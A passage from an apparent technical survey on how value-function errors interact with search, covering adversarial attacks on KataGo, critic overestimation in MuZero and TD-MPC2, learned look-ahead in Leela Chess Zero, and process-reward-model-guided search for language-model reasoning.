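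### How an opponent finds a critic's errors

In the experiments described so far, the agent's own planner found the errors, but someone else can also look for them. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, slightly changed camera images, which caused a world model to mistake one state for another. In a game, the opponent can exploit errors just by making legal moves that lead to positions the program misjudges.

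In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues steered KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, into positions its critic did not know. KataGo is built like AlphaZero but searches with the real rules of Go instead of a learned model, so the errors in its search come from the critic and the policy prior.

The researchers trained an adversary in many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost every game.

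They repeated the training against this protected version, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from its games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

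These are the adversary's results against the original KataGo. A visit is one simulation in KataGo's search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on powerful home computers. The last two results come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance.

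More search helps because the tree may reach the capture of the ring, or a position just before it that the critic evaluates correctly. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo evaluated the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more. But even a large increase in simulations makes the search only moderately deeper. In the 9×9 Go and Gomoku programs Guei and colleagues studied, increasing the simulations from 400 to more than 10,000 only doubled the average depth of the tree, from about 15 moves to 30. Until the search gets far enough, most positions it examines contain the same ring, so the critic probably makes the same mistake about all of them and averaging can't remove it.

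The policy prior may make this worse by directing visits to moves that would be good in a normal game. *Iterated adversarial training*, a commentary on games by a later adversary, suggests that the adversary leaves KataGo a long series of moves that each gain a few points, which may distract the search at the critical moment. The researchers are uncertain whether this matters much.

In these games, the opponent finds the error. KataGo's search chooses the moves that build the ring, but it would rarely reach such positions without an adversary steering the game towards them. People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. Training their adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. No one steers an agent without an opponent towards its critic's worst errors, so these win rates are weak evidence of how often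 its own search would find them.

### Attempts to make KataGo robust

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against a May 2023 version of KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, using a slightly different ring.

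Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested versions of KataGo with more than twice as much of this training. They also tried two other defences. One was to alternate between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other was to train a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. For each system, they trained new adversaries:

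| Defended system | Its visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used some form of the ring attack. They differed in the ring's size, its position and the shape of the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a human defender. Another adversary, which did not use a ring, beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. It set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This attack became much less effective when KataGo searched more.

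More search also helped after the nine rounds of training. That training had increased the computation needed for an attack, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's training computation, still won 81% of games when the defended program used 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The adversary from the last round still won 42% at 65,536 visits, so more search did not protect against every form of the attack.

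The vision transformer's defeat suggests that the convolutional network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. A program that only plays against itself has little reason to explore positions that neither side would choose, so the way it learns to judge whether stones are safe may work for ordinary groups but fail for rings. But the defended programs did train on many rings and still lost to new ones, so they seem to have learned the particular examples better than the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to beat them.

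## How search feeds back into the training of the critic and the policy

An agent that learns from its own searches, as KataGo does in self-play, gets data only from the states its choices lead to. The search chooses the actions, the resulting data train the critic, and the next search uses the updated critic. This loop corrects a value error if the agent acts on it and observes the result, but the error can persist if the search keeps steering the agent away from the states where it occurs.

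### What MuZero learns from its own searches

At every step, MuZero runs a search, takes an action, and stores the observation, the action, the real reward, the visit counts at the root and the average value at the root. Schrittwieser and colleagues train the policy prior to match each action's share of the root visits. In Atari, they train the critic to match

z = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿν

The r's are the rewards the agent actually received over the next n steps, and ν is the average root value of the search it ran n steps later. Using an estimate as part of a training target is called *bootstrapping*. In board games, the target is the final result.

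The corridor example shows how real rewards correct the critic. The agent has entered the side passage D, which the critic scores at 0.95 although its true value is 0. Suppose each round of training moves the score all the way to its target, and ν always equals the current score. With γ = 0.9 and n = 1, the score falls to 0.86 after one round and 0.33 after ten. With n = 5, it falls to 0.56 after one round and below 0.01 after ten. Without discounting, it would stay at 0.95 however long the agent remained in D. Training on board games avoids this problem by using the final result of each game as the target.

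Meanwhile, the bootstrapped part of the target spreads the error. When the agent moves from A to D, the one-step target for A is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86, although the agent will never earn anything from D. The estimated values of states that lead to A then start to rise too.

The search can also add its own errors to the targets. In the earlier example where one overrated leaf made B look better than A, the average value at the root after 19 simulations is 0.67, which is more than either action is worth. B has 53% of the visits, so the policy prior would learn to slightly prefer the worse action. Training on such results lets overestimates build up, as they do in Q-learning. If the agent plays B, the lower-than-predicted rewards reduce the critic's score. The policy prior changes only after new searches visit B less.

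MuZero Reanalyze repeats the search on old data with the latest network, which gives fresh targets without new experience. These targets include corrections the critic has already learned, but repeating the search can't supply rewards for actions the agent never took.

### Overrated actions that the agent never takes

*Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues, 2019) describes how good planning can leave a critic's error uncorrected. If the critic overrates an action, the search looks at what follows, finds less reward than the critic predicted, and picks another action. The decision is right, but the agent never takes the overrated action, so training never lowers the critic's estimate of it.

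"Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates" compares ways of training the critic on three tasks that involve stacking blocks, using a perfect simulator and ten simulations per decision in training. One agent trained its critic only on the actions it took. Its performance dropped sharply when the search was removed, and on two of the tasks it also got worse with much larger searches, which used the same poor estimates at their leaves. The paper's method, SAVE, did better on all three tasks. It also trains the critic on the search's value estimates for all the actions at a state, including those the agent rejected.

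TD-MPC2, the robot controller described earlier, has a similar problem. Its planner chooses the robot's actions, but the critic learns the value of a different policy, the policy prior. For a stored step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the critic's target is

r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here Q is the critic's score for taking an action in a state, and a′ is the action that the policy prior would take at s′. Training also pushes the prior towards actions with high scores, so a′ tends to be an action whose score is too high. The robot usually takes a different action at s′, so no real reward corrects the score for a′, and the error carries over into the score for the previous step.

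Lin and colleagues measured the result by running the policy prior for 100 episodes and comparing its average discounted return with the critic's estimate at the start:

| Task | Numbers the controller sets at each step | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid walking over slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% |

An overestimate of 2,159% means the score was almost 23 times the prior's real return. The planner gets a much higher return than the prior, so the score was probably closer to what the whole system achieved. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) trained TD-MPC2 on the same running task, where it averaged 136 points with its planner and 8 with the prior alone. Their points are undiscounted and come from separate training runs, so the comparison is rough.

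Lin and colleagues illustrate the cause with a world of six states, two of which end the task, where the critic overrates one of the two endings. Suppose the good ending is worth 10 and the critic scores it 10, while the bad ending is worth 0 and the critic scores it 12. From a starting point on the left, the route to the bad ending carries a penalty of 5. A planner that looks one step ahead includes this penalty, compares 10 with 7, and always goes to the good ending, so its experience never shows that the 12 is wrong. From a starting point on the right, neither route carries a penalty, so the same planner goes to the bad ending.

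A greedy agent that compared only the critic's scores would go to the bad ending from the left as well, receive nothing, and correct the critic immediately. The planner also corrects the critic after making its mistake on the right, so the example shows a delay in learning rather than a permanent error.

Lin and colleagues argue that the delay gets much worse over a training run, because the critic's errors push the prior further from the planner, and the data then cover even less of what the prior would do. Their theorem puts an upper limit on the difference in performance between the prior and the planner. With γ = 0.99 and three steps of lookahead, that limit grows more than 66-fold with each round of training, so it doesn't show that the real difference grows. Their measurements are better evidence. On the running task, the critic's error grew almost steadily over two million steps when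 the planner looked one step ahead. With three steps, it grew faster at first, then slowed down.

### Bringing the policy closer to the planner

Lin and colleagues' remedy, TD-M(PC)², changes how the policy prior learns. Their version trains the prior π to maximize the average of

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)

over the actions it would take. The middle term encourages some randomness. In the last term, μ is the planner's distribution over actions, stored when the agent visited s, so this term penalizes actions that the planner was unlikely to choose. Suppose β = 1, as in their main experiments, and ignore the tiny middle term. An action with a score of 12 and a probability of 0.001 under the planner gets a total of 5.1, while one with a score of 10 and a probability of 0.5 gets 9.3. The prior therefore learns to prefer the second action, and the critic's targets use fewer actions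 that nobody has tried.

The planner itself stays unconstrained, so it can still explore. The penalty starts only after the critic's scores reach a certain level, because applying it from the beginning sometimes held back learning.

The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and greatly reduced the overestimates on all four tasks. Average performance on a set of humanoid tasks more than doubled. On seven tasks from another benchmark, the average improved only slightly. Performance improved clearly on three dog tasks but changed little on the humanoid ones.

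Lin and colleagues also tried training the prior only to imitate the planner, without using the critic's scores. This worked nearly as well on the two tasks they tested. Most of the benefit on those tasks seems to come from keeping the prior near actions the planner has taken, rather than from balancing this against the critic's preferences.

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces BMPC, a method built around imitating the planner. The policy network learns to reproduce the planner's distribution over actions, and the critic learns the value of that policy. To calculate the critic's target, BMPC starts from a stored state, runs the current policy for one step in the learned model, and adds the predicted reward to the discounted estimated value of the next state. The target therefore never depends on an outdated policy, but real rewards affect the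 critic only through the model that predicts them.

Imitation targets go out of date as the planner improves, but planning again for every training example would be very slow. BMPC repeats the planning for only 20 examples in every tenth batch of 256, or 0.8% of the examples it trains on, and stores the results for reuse. On seven difficult tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, it reached 90% of its final performance after an average of 90,000 steps, while TD-MPC2 needed 360,000 to reach the same score.

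An experiment on two of these tasks helps explain the improvement. Wang, Guo and colleagues added an imitating policy to TD-MPC2 and used it only to suggest plans, while the critic kept learning the value of the old policy. This did not improve performance, which rose only when the critic learned the value of the imitating policy instead. The result is strong evidence that the mismatch between the planner and the critic's policy was limiting TD-MPC2's performance.

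Spieler and Behnke's tests show how much each system depends on its planner:

| Tasks | TD-MPC2 with planner | TD-MPC2 policy alone | BMPC with planner | BMPC policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (average score) | 657 | 367 | 711 | 706 |
| HumanoidBench without Reach (average score) | 150 | 34 | 289 | 187 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 67% | 38% | 58% | 83% |

Reach has much higher scores than the other seven HumanoidBench tasks and would dominate their average. Imitation almost eliminates the gap on DeepMind Control, but not on HumanoidBench. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, BMPC's policy succeeded more often without the planner. With three training runs per task, that difference could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if the planner were exploiting errors that the policy had not learned to exploit.

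### When the critic underestimates

Spieler and Behnke also measured the critic's errors on Dog Run. TD-MPC2's critic overestimated early in training but underestimated by the end, and its errors were smaller than those Lin and colleagues had found. BMPC's errors were smaller still. A version of TD-MPC2 trained without a planner also had small errors but performed worse. Its small errors fit the mismatch explanation, because without a planner the policy prior collects its own data. The result also shows that a critic can estimate a poor policy's value accurately without helping much to find a better policy.

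They then used BMPC's much stronger policy to control the dog and checked the other critics' predictions. The critic trained without a planner gave almost the same low value to every episode, apparently because it had never encountered such good actions. The critic trained with TD-MPC2's planner also underestimated the values, but by much less, probably because the planner's varied sampling had exposed it to more good actions during training.

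The direction of the error may therefore depend on which policy chooses the actions. A policy trained to maximize a critic's scores will favour actions that the critic overrates, so the critic tends to overestimate when tested on that policy. BMPC's policy was trained without these critics, so it does not favour the actions they overrate, and a critic that was not trained on excellent results is likely to predict more ordinary ones. The error also depends on which returns the critic's predictions are compared with. On Dog Run, TD-MPC2 scored 358 with its planner and 89 with the prior alone, so a critic that predicted the prior's returns exactly would greatly underestimate the planner's.

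These explanations don't fully settle the disagreement. The two groups measured different dog tasks, with only three training runs each, and TD-MPC2's results on Dog Run varied widely. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the mechanism may be more complex than steady overestimation.

BMPC's critic also made larger errors in episodes with lower returns. The rank correlation between error and return was −0.74 when the policy acted alone and −0.66 with the usual planner. Planning may weaken the link because the agent can correct its course at every step. But the correlation doesn't show that value errors caused the bad episodes, because a dog that stumbles for some other reason may also end up in states that the critic's training data didn't cover well.

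### How much search helps through training

The experiments with BMPC suggest that a policy can learn much of what a planner does. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured this for MuZero on eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban, Atari games and robot control. They turned the full search on or off for producing the policy's training targets, for choosing actions during training, and for choosing actions in the final test. In the scores below, 0% is the performance of an untrained network and 100% is that of the complete MuZero.

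| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Actions during training | 66.7% |
| Training targets and actions during training | 90.3% |
| All of these and the final test | 100% |

Full search scored about 53 points higher than the one-step version, and about 44 of those points remained when the trained network acted without search. Searching during the final test made little difference on most tasks, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum.

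More search in the final test sometimes lowered scores. With 625 simulations per move, the median score across tasks was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. Performance collapsed when MuZero's tree search was replaced with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy prior.

In Sokoban, each state has five actions, so breadth-first search can score each action once with five simulations. An agent that searched this way and took the highest-scoring action did much worse than the policy prior alone. This happened even when the search used the real simulator, so errors in the learned model were not the cause. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues suggest that the critic makes larger errors about actions the prior rarely chooses.

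The prior had learned from searches guided by its own earlier versions, and those searches seldom visited the unlikely actions that the critic misjudged. The prior therefore avoided many mistakes that using the critic directly would have caused. The policy is more likely to inherit an error about an action that the search visits often, and to keep that error if the agent seldom takes the action and sees the result.

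Training a policy on visit counts can also introduce errors that don't come from the critic. Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues built a task called Tightrope, a chain of 11 states with 100 actions in each. In one version, the only reward comes at the end of the chain, and 95 of the 100 actions end the attempt. A search with ten simulations mostly tries those actions, and a policy trained on its visit counts learns to try them again. An agent modelled on AlphaZero had trouble with this version, while SAVE, which learns from the values the search finds, did much better. With larger searches on simpler versions of the task, both methods worked reliably.

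### Look-ahead inside a chess network

MuZero's policy played Atari well without search, which led Schrittwieser and colleagues to suggest that it had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". Such a network may simply have learned which moves tend to be good, or it may have learned to look ahead internally.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for learned look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a program built like AlphaZero. They turned off its search and studied its policy network, which learns from the visit counts of searches. The network has a separate set of internal numbers, or activations, for each square of the board. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not, each with a known best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves.

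The researchers changed each puzzle's position slightly so that the right move was different. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the changed position. If this made the right move much less likely, the network had been using information stored at that square. The square where the *third* move would land mattered far more than most others. Replacing its activations at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%.

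One part of the network carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In over a tenth of the puzzles, disabling this connection alone lowered the probability of the right move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. A simple classifier trained on the network's activations identified the third move with 92% accuracy.

The puzzles were chosen to make look-ahead likely, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela uses it in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line, but that this depends heavily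 on the position. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traced an internal plan in a network that plays Sokoban, and found that the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares on a very large level. When the researchers adjusted the network's weights to make the plan reach further, it solved the level.

A policy network can find a move by looking ahead and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network had the right move at an intermediate layer but finally chose another. It also showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually preferred a quiet move. When the researchers altered the activations to weaken its preference for safe play,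 it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the chosen move, so the critic did not cause most of these mistakes. A search would also have given the right move almost all of the weight in the policy's training target. The policy had still failed to learn to prefer such moves, probably because safe moves are better in most of the positions it trained on. A policy trained to copy a search can therefore pick up some of the critic's errors and also develop errors that the critic doesn't have.

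These studies identify moves that the network represents and show that they affect its choice, but they don't show why it chooses one line over another. It might choose lines that lead to positions likely to be won, or lines that resemble those its training searches visited most, and the experiments could give the same results in either case. When Leela's policy gets a puzzle wrong, it usually doesn't choose the move that its own critic rates highest. A policy can therefore learn from a search that selects for the critic's score, and even look ahead, without selecting for that score itself.

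## Language-model search guided by process reward models

A program can search over a language model's reasoning steps much as AlphaZero searches over moves, using a process reward model (PRM) as the value function. Small searches usually beat a single attempt. Larger ones often do no better than picking the best of several complete solutions, and some do worse, mainly because they discard good partial solutions early.

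### What changes when the states are text

A Go position allows a few hundred moves, so a program can assign a prior probability to every one. A reasoning step of 30 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10¹⁵⁰ possible versions. The search can only consider the few that the language model generates, between two and twenty for each partial solution in the experiments below. This keeps the search away from most of the strange text that the critic would overrate, but it also rules out any solution that the model wouldn't have generated on its own.

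Labels are also scarcer for a process reward model (PRM) than for a Go program. A Go program can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine the result of each game. People and programs both make mistakes when they judge whether a line of algebra is a good step. Zhang and colleagues labelled 860,000 solutions in two automatic ways, by completing each solution from each of its steps and by asking a language model to judge the steps. The two methods agreed on the location of the error in only about 40% of cases, so at least one of them was wrong in each of the other 60%. A PRM trained only on the cases where they agreed was about as good at finding errors as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

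Beam search can't return to a partial solution it has pruned. If it overrates a bad one, it wastes some text extending it, but if it discards the last one that could still lead to the right answer, the search fails. Beam search takes less compute than Monte Carlo tree search, however, and most of the experiments below use it.

### Predicting success and judging correctness

Unlike PRMs that predict eventual success, PRMs that judge whether steps are correct don't estimate a value, so a search can't always use them to rank partial solutions by their chance of success. Suppose one partial solution only restates the problem, while another has already found the right equation, and the language model would finish them correctly 30% and 80% of the time. A perfect predictor of success would score them 0.3 and 0.8, but a perfect judge of correctness would give both 1.0, so a search that relies on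 it would not rank the second higher.

Widely used PRMs differ on this point. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) describes Skywork-o1-Open-PRM as an estimator of success, so the paper scores a whole solution by that model's score at the last step. It describes Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as a detector of the first error, and uses that model's lowest score across all the steps.

Beam search seems to work better when the model guiding it is trained on outcomes. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a critic trained only on whether final answers were right ranked partial solutions fairly well. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels (step labels that a model supplies) did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations. The paper's method learns from both steps and outcomes. With the larger of two PRMs and 12 continuations per partial solution,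 it beat the outcome-trained critic by 4.9 points on each of two mathematics benchmarks.

### Guided search against repeated sampling

Instead of searching, a language model can simply write many solutions independently. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared this approach with search in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They tested two language models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH, which has five levels of difficulty. One critic was a value model trained on final answers. The other was a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which come from completing a solution from each step, so it too learned something close to a chance of success.

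Their beam search generated eight continuations for every partial solution it kept. They compared a beam of width N with N independent solutions and measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

With one solution each, search was far ahead. On GSM8K, search with the PRM led by more than 20 percentage points. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind repeated sampling, and at 32 it was about 5 points lower. On MATH, the value model's search lost its lead at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. These are the differences between search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points of coverage:

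| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The value model's loss on Level 5 problems at 32 solutions grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points when the researchers left those problems out of the training data. Guided search lost most of its advantage on hard and unfamiliar problems, where correct solutions are rare and search is supposed to help most.

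The comparison favors search because it counts only finished solutions. With a beam of one, search generates eight candidates at every step and discards seven, so it produces roughly eight times as much text as a single independent attempt. At 32 solutions, search does worse than independent attempts despite the extra text.

Coverage, however, favours repeated sampling. Thirty-two independent solutions differ from the first line, while the 32 survivors of a beam search may all descend from a few early steps and share the mistakes in them. Coverage is the right measure when a program can check every finished answer exactly, as it can for formal proofs. Without such a program, a user who needs one answer must still choose among the 32, and the experiment doesn't show which method would lead to a better choice.

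To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues had the language model complete each partial solution 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. They called a partial solution valid if any completion reached the right answer. In searches with the value model that kept eight partial solutions out of 64, 77% to 89% of failures happened because the value model discarded every valid one. In the rest, the language model had not written a valid one. They didn't repeat this analysis for the PRM.

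Generating more candidates at the first step, up to 256, did little to help. The share of problems with a valid candidate continued to grow, but the share for which the critic kept a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

In one test, choosing partial solutions almost at random kept a valid candidate more often than the critic's ranking did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on unfamiliar problems. These results are from the most random setting, where a candidate scored 1 was only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one scored 0. The scores must contain some information, since search wins easily when it keeps only one solution. The ranking probably does worse because the eight highest-scoring candidates resemble one another, so when one is wrong, the others usually are too.

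### Scores that are less reliable early in a solution

Cinquin and colleagues tested more kinds of search on more problems and measured whether the final answer was right. They used 23 sets of mathematics problems, one 7-billion-parameter language model, and the Qwen PRM described above.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the score at the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, by total score | 71.9% |
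| Beam search, by current score | 71.8% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

Best-of-8's lead over beam search and Monte Carlo tree search is small enough to be chance. The tree searches generated considerably more text, so on this evidence their extra computation gained nothing. At least one of the eight independent solutions was right for 79.8% of the problems, so the PRM failed to select an available right answer for about 7% of the problems.

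*Greedy best-first search* always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, and stops when it finishes one. It probably did poorly because it compares partial solutions of different lengths. A partial solution with two steps has had fewer chances to go wrong than one with ten, so a PRM that scores steps by detecting errors may favor shorter ones, and the search may keep returning to them. Ordinary greedy search also finishes only one solution, but it compares candidates of equal length and did far better.

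Cinquin and colleagues also tried to maximize the PRM's score more thoroughly. At each step, their method uses the scores seen so far to estimate how much another candidate would improve on the best one, and it stops when the expected improvement falls below a threshold. If the PRM ranked partial solutions correctly, this method should have beaten the others. It reached 70.5% with a constant threshold and 71.4% with one that changed during the search, both significantly below best-of-8. Raising the number of candidates in greedy search from 6 to 20 didn't help either.

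The correlation between the PRM's scores and whether the final answer was correct was about 0.5 near the last step and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues interpret this as the PRM becoming less reliable further from the answer. However, some of the decline would occur even with a perfect critic, because the outcome is still undecided early in a solution. If every opening step gave the language model the same 70% chance of success, the correct score for each would be 0.7, and these scores would not correlate with the result. The failure of the more thorough searches is better evidence that the PRM's early scores are unreliable.

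Whatever its cause, the decline puts beam search at a disadvantage, because beam search starts discarding solutions at the first step, when the scores are least informative. Best-of-N uses the scores only once, on finished solutions, where they are most informative. The version of Monte Carlo tree search tested here also used only the scores of finished solutions. Yu and colleagues, too, got better results from scoring finished solutions. They had the language model finish each partial solution once, then ranked the partial solution by the value model's score for the finished version. On MATH, this kept a valid candidate 1.7 percentage points more often than scoring the partial solution directly.

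The result may also be partly because the Qwen PRM was trained to detect errors, but Cinquin and colleagues judged it on how well it estimates whether a partial solution can still succeed. They tested only this PRM with its companion language model, so a critic trained to predict success could do better.

### How selection errors add up over many steps

Joo and Klabjan work out how often a greedy search will leave the path to a right answer. They call a partial solution *viable* if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. Suppose that at one step the candidates include N₊ viable ones and N₋ non-viable ones, and that each score equals the true value plus a limited systematic error and an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The probability that the highest-scoring candidate is non-viable is then at least

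Φ(a)^N₊ · [1 − Φ(a + Γ/σ)^N₋]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before the random errors are included. The number a sets a cutoff, and the bound holds for every a, so the best choice is the one that makes the expression largest.

The first factor is the probability that no viable candidate has a random error above *a* standard deviations. It shrinks as N₊ grows, because each extra viable candidate is another chance for a high score. The second factor is the probability that at least one non-viable candidate has an error large enough to pass the cutoff despite starting Γ lower. It grows with N₋ and shrinks as Γ/σ rises. If both events happen, a non-viable candidate wins.

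For example, suppose two of 16 candidates are viable, and both lead the other 14 by one standard deviation of the error. At a = 0.45 the factors are 0.45 and 0.66, so the search fails at least 30% of the time. The bound is loose because a non-viable candidate can also win in other ways. Calculating the failure probability directly gives 56%, or 3% if the lead is three standard deviations.

A greedy search fails if it picks a non-viable candidate at any step, so these risks compound. With a 3% chance of failure at each of 20 steps, it still has a viable partial solution at the end only 54% of the time. A wider beam helps a lot, because the search then fails only if non-viable candidates fill every place in the beam. In the first example, keeping four of the 16 candidates instead of one lowers the chance of losing both viable ones from 56% to 16%.

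Joo and Klabjan warn that generating more candidates may not solve the problem, because it adds non-viable candidates along with viable ones. Under their assumptions, however, it often helps. If the example has 32 candidates, four of them viable, greedy search fails 50% of the time instead of 56%. Likewise, in the optimizer's curse, independent normal errors inflate the winning score, but more options still improve the choice.

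*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* reaches a gloomier conclusion by assuming that exactly one candidate is correct, however many there are. If the correct candidate leads the others by Δ, the best wrong score overtakes it on average at about

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

candidates. A lead of 2.33 standard deviations gives 16. The paper treats this as the point beyond which searching is likely to do harm. But if one candidate in n is correct, a random choice is right only one time in n, and choosing by score always beats that if Δ is positive. The formula therefore shows when the correct candidate will usually lose, which is a weaker claim than that searching is worse than not searching.

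Independent errors thus explain why guided search often fails, but they don't easily explain why more candidates would make it worse. Errors shared by similar solutions explain this better. If the PRM overrates a particular false shortcut, every candidate that uses it gets a high score, and these candidates can fill the beam. Joo and Klabjan designed their remedy for such shared errors, though they acknowledge that their bound doesn't cover them.

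### The maximin selection rule

The remedy changes only how the search decides which partial solutions to keep. Ordinary beam search keeps the m candidates with the highest scores. Joo and Klabjan keep the set of m candidates that maximizes

(sum of the scores) − B · √(sum of the similarities between all pairs)

The similarity of two partial solutions is a number from 0 to 1, computed by comparing the PRM's internal representations of them. The sum counts every pair in both orders and includes each candidate's similarity to itself, which is 1. The square root is therefore √4 = 2 for two identical candidates and √2 ≈ 1.41 for two completely different ones.

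Suppose B = 0.5 and the search can keep two candidates. Two near-copies that each score 0.9 get 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. Two unrelated candidates that score 0.9 and 0.7 get 1.6 − 0.71 = 0.89, so the rule keeps them instead.

If the PRM's error changes smoothly between similar partial solutions and B limits its overall size, the penalty equals the largest total error that the chosen set could have. Near-copies have a larger possible total error because the PRM will overrate all of them if it overrates one. The rule therefore picks the set with the best guaranteed total value, which is why the method is called *maximin* search. When the search keeps only one candidate, the penalty is the same for every option, so the rule doesn't change which candidate a greedy search picks.

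B is unknown in practice, so Joo and Klabjan estimate it from how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution. They acknowledge that this is a rough guide to how unstable the PRM is. The guarantee holds only if the estimate is large enough.

They tested the rule at budgets of 16 and 64 solutions, using two small language models and the Skywork PRM, on GSM8K, 500 MATH problems, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult American high-school competition. Maximin search came first or tied for first in 14 of the 16 comparisons. By their published accuracies, it beat ordinary PRM-guided beam search by about 2 percentage points on average, and best-of-N by about 1.4. It took 0.27% longer to run at the smaller budget.

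The paper reports an average relative improvement of 17–35% over ordinary guided search, but the accuracies in its results table give about 3–28%. Most of the improvement comes from AIME, where the largest gain, from 8.9% to 16.7%, is only about two more problems solved out of 30. The gains on MATH, of up to 4.4 points, are measured on many more problems.

Joo and Klabjan also added random noise to the PRM's scores. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ordinary guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. This suggests that keeping varied candidates also protects against errors that aren't shared. However, the test used only 100 problems, and the paper gives two different accuracies for ordinary search without noise, 76% and 71%.

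### Training a policy on PRM scores

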